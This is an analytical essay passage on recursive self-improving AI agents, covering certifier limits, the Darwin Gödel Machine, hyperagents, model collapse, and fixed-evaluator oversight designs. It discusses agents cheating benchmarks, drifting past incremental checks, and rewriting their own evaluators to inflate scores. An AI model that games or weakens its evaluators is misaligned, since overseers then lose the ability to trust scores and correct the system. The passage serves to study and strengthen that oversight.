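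The preprint later proves that if a verifier checks only a program's behaviour on finitely many inputs, and accepts every program that passes, it will accept some programs that misbehave on other inputs. This is a good reason not to rely on tests alone, but a verifier can also read the code. For example, no finite number of tests can establish that a program always answers 2, but if the program's code is "answer 2 to every input", a verifier can establish this by reading it.

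The top verifier in a finite tower still has no verifier above it, so people have to trust it for some other reason, such as its simplicity or its record. HOL4 is the top verifier in Davis and Myreen's work. Adding another level does not remove the need to trust something, but it can still catch errors if it works differently from the level below.

### Every case and this case

Rice's theorem implies that every certifier makes a mistake about some program, but no single program causes every certifier to make a mistake. For any particular program, one of two trivial certifiers, "accept everything" or "reject everything", gives the right answer. It is more useful to ask whether we can prove, in a theory we have reason to trust, that a particular program is safe.

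A theory can be too weak to prove a program safe even when a stronger theory can. Suppose a program searches for a contradiction in T and does something harmful only if it finds one. If T is consistent, the program is safe, but T cannot prove that it is safe. T + Con(T) can prove it easily. Whether we accept that proof depends on whether we have reason to believe T is consistent.

Developers can also choose which programs to submit for certification. If they cannot prove one design safe, they can write another whose safety is easier to prove. Davis wrote each new proof checker in Milawa together with a proof for the previous checker to verify, so he did not need a method for verifying every possible checker.

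## What self-modifying AI systems change and what they keep fixed

Davis could supply a proof with each of Milawa's checkers because he could state exactly what a correct checker does. Nobody can yet state as precisely what makes an AI agent good at repairing software, so developers of self-modifying agents test new versions on sample tasks instead. In most of these systems, a language model (a neural network trained to predict text) modifies its harness, which is the code and text around the model, including its instructions, tools and memory. The model's weights stay the same.

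### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with programming tests. Their system starts with one agent, which has a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Each round then goes as follows:

1. A fixed routine picks a parent from the archive, which contains every agent so far that can still edit code. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
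2. The parent's language model reads the logs of its test results and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent receives this proposal as a programming task and carries it out on its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and may go on to further tests, with up to 200 tasks for the strongest agents.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, which come from Python software projects, up from 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to view files by line, to replace single passages instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

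Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents. A certifier that accepted only improvements would have rejected both. The archive kept them, and their descendants eventually outperformed every earlier agent.

The gains carried over to another model and another benchmark. The SWE-bench run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced it, the first agent solved 19.0% of tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score, although no version had trained on that benchmark.

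The system cannot change its language model or benchmark tasks, which come from outside, or the rules for keeping agents and choosing parents. The ability to edit single passages was new to the agent's code, but many programming tools written by people already have it, so the language model probably learned of it from its training data. The larger system that includes the model may therefore already have contained the idea. Self-modification still mattered, since progress soon slowed when the first agent made all the changes to later ones.

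### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine also could not edit one part of the improvement procedure, a handwritten routine that turned test results into instructions for the next change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) considered adding a higher-level system to improve this routine, but objected that the new system would need improving too, which leads to an infinite regress. They instead combined the agent that does the tasks and the agent that makes the changes, called the meta agent, into a single program that the meta agent can edit.

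They tested this design on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, and on writing reward functions to train a simulated robot. The table gives median scores over five runs on tasks that the agents had not seen:

| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
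| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The first agent scored zero on papers because it did not give its answers in the required format, so part of the later gain came from fixing the format. The full system did about as well as the version people adapted by hand (the differences were not statistically significant) and clearly better than the version with a fixed meta agent.

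Another experiment tested whether the meta agent had become better at improving other agents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues moved agents from the finished runs to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and kept the meta agent fixed for 50 rounds. The median gain was zero with the original meta agent and 0.620 with one from the finished runs, even when the grading agent was the original one. The later meta agents had added records of past scores and notes on what had worked, and consulted these before making more changes.

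This is good evidence that a program can improve its own method of improvement, but weaker evidence that such gains compound. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds, runs that started with the transferred agents reached 0.640 and runs that started from scratch reached 0.610, which is not a significant difference. The earlier experience may therefore have given the agents a head start without raising the level they could reach. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) argues that a claim of recursive gains requires evidence that successive inherited changes improve later adaptation. The transfer experiment compares an early improver with a late one without testing each one in between, and its designers acknowledge that they have not shown unbounded or accelerating improvement.

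In hyperagents, the language model, the tasks and the evaluation are still fixed. The rule for choosing parents is also fixed in the main experiments, although preliminary tests let the system change it.

*MetaSkill-Evolve* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also lets the improvement procedure change. Its agents frequently revise a written guide to the task and, less often, a second guide that describes how to make revisions. The language model stays fixed. On three benchmarks, accuracy on new tasks was 23.54, 16.09 and 1.92 percentage points higher than with the same model and no guide.

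Whether such changes are worth the computation they use is less certain. *Dalek* (2026) cites a comparison in which, with equal feedback and total computation, automatic changes to the harness did not consistently do better than using more computation on each task. Since the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agents make several attempts at a task, part of their gain may come from extra computation. *Dalek* also describes STOP, a program that improves other programs and then its own text. Over successive rounds, its average performance rose when the fixed model inside it was GPT-4 but fell with weaker models.

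### One operation for every level

Meta^n (Kim, Lee, Jwa and Kang, 2026) responds to the regress differently. It applies a fixed operation, Ω, repeatedly to its own products, according to Envisioning's glossary entry *Meta^n (Recursive Self-Improvement through Emergent Depth)* (2026). According to Turing Post, a newsletter on AI, the process starts with an ordinary problem-solving agent. The first new layer examines this agent's code, results and failures, and adds strategic advice and reusable tools. The next layer examines what the first one produced, and so on, while the original agent and Ω stay the same.

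The process adds layers until it converges, so the number of layers is not fixed in advance. Kripke's construction of a truth predicate also stops when another round changes nothing. His rules guarantee that it reaches this point, but a language model can keep producing different text, so a designer has to decide when the differences are small enough to stop.

Meta^n shows in practice that a new level doesn't always need a new kind of rule from above. The same operation produces every layer, just as one procedure produces every consistency statement in a progression of theories. The layers can differ because each works on different material.

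A summary of *Meta^n* on the DAIR.AI Academy website reports that, with two language models, it outperformed earlier self-improving agents on all eight groups of benchmarks and was the only method to score above zero on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. The summary also says that systems that edit themselves reach only about two levels, because they must keep some of their editing machinery fixed to remain stable. But Meta^n keeps all of Ω fixed, so any advantage does not come from making more of itself editable. The rankings also do not show how much of the advantage comes from the layers and how much from the extra computation they use.

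### What gets improved, and who checks it

These systems are a small part of a large literature. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey published in July, classified 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 by what the system improves:

- 393 concern how a system behaves once it is in use, which includes changes to its harness.
- 340 concern training on data or rewards that the system produces.
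- 318 concern the evaluator, which determines what counts as better.
- 139 concern AI systems that do AI research.
- 60 concern theory, limits and safety.

Second, the survey classifies papers by how closed the loop is: a person reviews every change, people audit the results of an automatic test, or the system adopts changes without human review. Nearly all the papers, including those on the Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents, fall in the middle group. The counts are approximate because one person classified the papers with the help of keyword rules, and about one in seven of the 379 papers in a supplementary search were largely off-topic.

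Chen and colleagues also distinguish bounded self-refinement, where an external evaluator stays fixed, from open-ended self-improvement, where the criteria or machinery of improvement can change and nothing external stays fixed. Hyperagents fall between the two because they change the machinery but not the evaluator. The survey finds that self-improvement works best where the evaluator is strongest. Evaluators range from formal proof checkers, the strongest, to a model's unaided opinion of its own work, the weakest.

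Developers' use of AI in research is harder to assess because outsiders see only what the companies publish. Chen and colleagues cite an essay by the AI company Anthropic, which reports that its model Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026. According to the essay, AI systems were still much weaker at choosing which research problems matter. Chen and colleagues use the essay to frame their survey's subject, not as evidence.

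A system may also be able to change its method and still not do so. Turing Post describes *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, a study by researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere, in which AI agents trained other models. The agents completed 5,111 training runs and raised average benchmark scores from 10.4% to 23.0%. But they tried a different training strategy in only about 2% of cases, and mostly made small adjustments to their first plan. Memory and feedback raised their scores but did not make them reconsider the plan. Human advice changed which plan they started with, but they kept to that one too. Nothing in their rules prevented a change of strategy, so the closure argument does not explain this limit.

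### Training on self-generated data

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that a model cannot improve merely by learning to reproduce its own output. The paper, which revises an argument Zenil first published in January 2026, describes what happens when each generation of a model trains on a mixture of outside data and text from the previous generation.

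Let P be the outside distribution, which gives the probability of each possible text, and let Qₜ be the model's distribution in generation t. If outside data make up a share αₜ of the mixture and the next model reproduces the mixture exactly, then

Qₜ₊₁ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ.

Each generation therefore multiplies the gap between the model and P by 1 − αₜ. With 10% outside data in every generation, about half a percent of the original gap remains after 50 generations. With no outside data, the gap never changes.

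Exact copying therefore causes neither improvement nor decline. Models decline because real training uses finite samples. A phrase with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of being absent from a thousand samples. If the next model gives it a probability of zero, the phrase can return only through outside data. Repeated losses of this kind contribute to what researchers call model collapse.

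Zenil and colleagues now reject as too strong the claim that the outside share must stay above some fixed level. Suppose the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The remaining fraction of the gap after t generations is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × t/(t+1) = 1/(t+1),

which approaches zero although the outside share does too. If the shares fall faster, as in 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, more than half the gap remains forever. The model thus approaches P only if the shares, added together, grow without limit or some generation uses outside data alone. This result assumes exact copying. If every generation learns from the same number of samples, random losses continue, and a shrinking supply of outside data eventually cannot make up for them.

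The model measures closeness to P, which is a reasonable measure of decline but a poor measure of progress. If P is human writing, a language model that matched it perfectly would write only as well as people do. The formula also does not describe the Darwin Gödel Machine, which does not train a language model on its own output and selects programs by testing them.

Zenil and colleagues' broader claim does apply to such systems. They hold that self-improvement requires a criterion other than agreement with the system's present output, so that something can prove the system wrong. The criterion need not come from people or new data. A proof checker can supply it, and so can the rules of a game, as they did for AlphaZero. In the paper's title, they call self-improvement "not near" without "symbolic model synthesis", by which they mean building and testing explicit programs, equations or rules.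 But any neural system that does this qualifies under their definition, and the Darwin Gödel Machine already writes and tests programs. Their argument is a good reason to doubt a loop that only imitates and judges itself, but it does not show that self-improvement in general is far off.

### Does self-improvement require introspection?

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose a different limit, based on John von Neumann's observation that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build machines at least as complex. They suggest that self-improving AI has a similar threshold, which a system can cross only if it can form, access and use a sufficiently complete description of the part it is improving.

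They use Kleene's recursion theorem to construct a program that simulates its own code, and propose that this ability, which they call introspection, is necessary for fully autonomous self-improvement. They present the threshold as a hypothesis and note that nobody has a suitable measure of a language model's complexity. They judge that current models have only "quasi-introspection", but say that this judgment is based on the models' design and does not follow from Kleene's theorem alone.

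Whether a system is above the threshold depends on which part it is improving. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine can read all the code in its harness, which is the part it changes. It has no description of its language model's weights, but it doesn't change those. By this standard, the agent has the access it needs, but it still relies on a benchmark to find out which changes help.

Introspection also does not seem to be necessary for improvement. A program could copy its own file, change one character at random, and keep the copy if it passes more tests. It would need access to its text, but it would not have to simulate or understand itself. Most of its changes would be useless or harmful, but it could still improve over time. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang could object that such a program depends on outside tests and so is not fully autonomous. But the tests could be a fixed part of the program,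 and it would still improve without introspection.

The evidence for a threshold may also reflect the lack of a reliable way to check answers, rather than poor self-knowledge. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang point out that having a model revise its own answers usually stops helping after a few rounds, and that models often fail to correct their reasoning without outside feedback. Either cause could explain this, but the 2026 survey supports the lack of a reliable check, since the same kinds of system do better when they have a proof checker or can run their code.

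### When the modifying part is also modified

If every part of a system can change, it is unclear what makes a later version the same system. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that one part can modify another only if something stays unmodified, at least during the change. He calls this a supplement. In his view, once a system can modify how it recognises itself, nothing unconditionally guarantees that it remains the same system.

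Perrier uses three operators on the system's possible states. U updates the system, D tells states apart, and R represents the system to itself. Two operators commute if their order makes no difference, and [U, D] = UD − DU measures how far U and D are from commuting. A feature can serve as a stable identity if U never moves the system into or out of the set of states with that feature. This means that the projector Π, which picks out those states, commutes with U.

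His main theorem is that if R is built from D and from operators that commute with U, then [U, R] is a sum of terms that each contain [U, D]. For example, if R consists of applying D twice, then

[U, D²] = [U, D]D + D[U, D].

This calculation correctly shows that if updates interfere with how the system tells states apart, they usually interfere with its self-description too, although the terms can cancel.

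Any operator that commutes with both U and D also commutes with [U, D] = UD − DU. Perrier also claims that having to commute with [U, D] is an "additional" constraint on a projector that commutes with U and D, but this requirement excludes nothing further.

A small example shows that a system can change its evaluator and still keep an identity in Perrier's strongest sense. Suppose its state consists of a serial number, 1 or 2, and an evaluator setting, A or B. Each update U switches the setting but keeps the number. Let D pick out the states with setting A, and let R equal D. Then U and D don't commute, because an update changes setting A to B. But the projector that picks out serial number 1 commutes with U, D and R.

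Whether identity survives therefore depends on what else stays fixed. A serial number can identify a system without giving anyone a reason to trust it. Perrier requires something to stay unmodified during each change, but every part can still change eventually, just as the sailors can replace every plank of their boat in turn.

Perrier notes that version records and signed releases identify ordinary software from outside the program. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive similarly records which agent produced which. Such a record can establish that one version descends from another, but safety tests on the ancestor are evidence about the descendant only if the descendant still has the properties that made the ancestor safe.

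### Which theorems apply without proofs?

These agents adopt changes without proving anything about them, so Gödel's and Löb's theorems do not limit what the agents can become. The Löbian obstacle would arise if an agent had to prove, within its own theory, that everything its successors prove is true.

The simulation argument applies because a fixed program with the same language model, tasks and random numbers could reproduce an entire run, including every change to the meta agent. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that hyperagents are not constrained by their initial implementation. This is true in the sense that later code can differ in any way from the first version, but the initial program, its inputs and chance still determine which code appears. The bound on complexity also applies, but it matters little in practice because the language model already contains so much information.

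Rice's theorem and the results on certifiers by Moser and colleagues apply to any automatic test, whether or not it uses proofs. A system can still measure how many of 200 tasks an agent solves within a time limit, but it is difficult to infer from that score the ability it is supposed to measure.

Statistics can help with this step. If an agent is tested on 200 tasks drawn independently from a large collection, Hoeffding's inequality implies that its score is within ten percentage points of its success rate on the whole collection, with at least 95% probability. For the same guarantee to cover 80 agents at once, the margin must be about 14 points. But this holds only if nobody used those tasks to design the agents. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, parent agents read logs of their test results before proposing changes, so the guarantee does not cover scores on those tasks. Scores on tasks that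 played no part in the run are better evidence, but even they do not establish how an agent will behave on different kinds of tasks, or whether it is safe.

### The evaluator and human oversight

If the evaluator is in the fixed part, people can inspect it before the system starts, and a score has the same meaning for the hundredth version as for the first. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent with this design. A language model proposes changes to the agent, including to its own instructions, but a fixed program called the kernel decides whether to adopt them. The kernel:

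- rejects any change to its own files
- tests the new version both on tasks used during development and on tasks kept separate
- allows scores to fall by no more than 0.03, to account for random variation
- allows the cost to rise to at most 1.5 times that of the current version
- holds any gain above 0.3 for human review.

The last rule is useful because a sudden large gain may mean the agent has found a way to cheat the test. But changes that are each acceptable can add up to an unacceptable result. If the kernel compares each version only with the one before, ten changes could raise the cost to almost 58 times the original. Small losses in score could accumulate in the same way, so overseers should also compare new versions with the original.

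A fixed evaluator also cannot detect harm that it doesn't measure. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that a system selected only for benchmark scores may become less safe over successive generations. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) similarly argues that better performance does not show that a system has stayed safe. People have to look for such problems separately and improve the evaluator when they find them.

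If the system can change its own evaluator, a higher score may only mean that the test has become easier. An evaluator that gives every program full marks would also give itself full marks. The old evaluator could reject it by checking its scores on programs whose quality people already know, so it matters which of the two judges the change. The old evaluator can govern its own replacement, as a constitution's amendment procedure can, but this does not guarantee that the replacement is better.

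Zhang, Yuan and Zhang's Red Queen Gödel Machine lets evaluators and agents evolve together, but in separate periods meant to keep the standard stable. This should make scores within a period easier to compare than scores from different periods. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines recursive improvement as gains across generations under one fixed evaluator. By that definition, a system that keeps changing its evaluator can show recursive improvement only if someone also measures its versions with a fixed evaluator. Overseers can do this by keeping a copy of the original evaluator and some unused test tasks where the system cannot read or change them.
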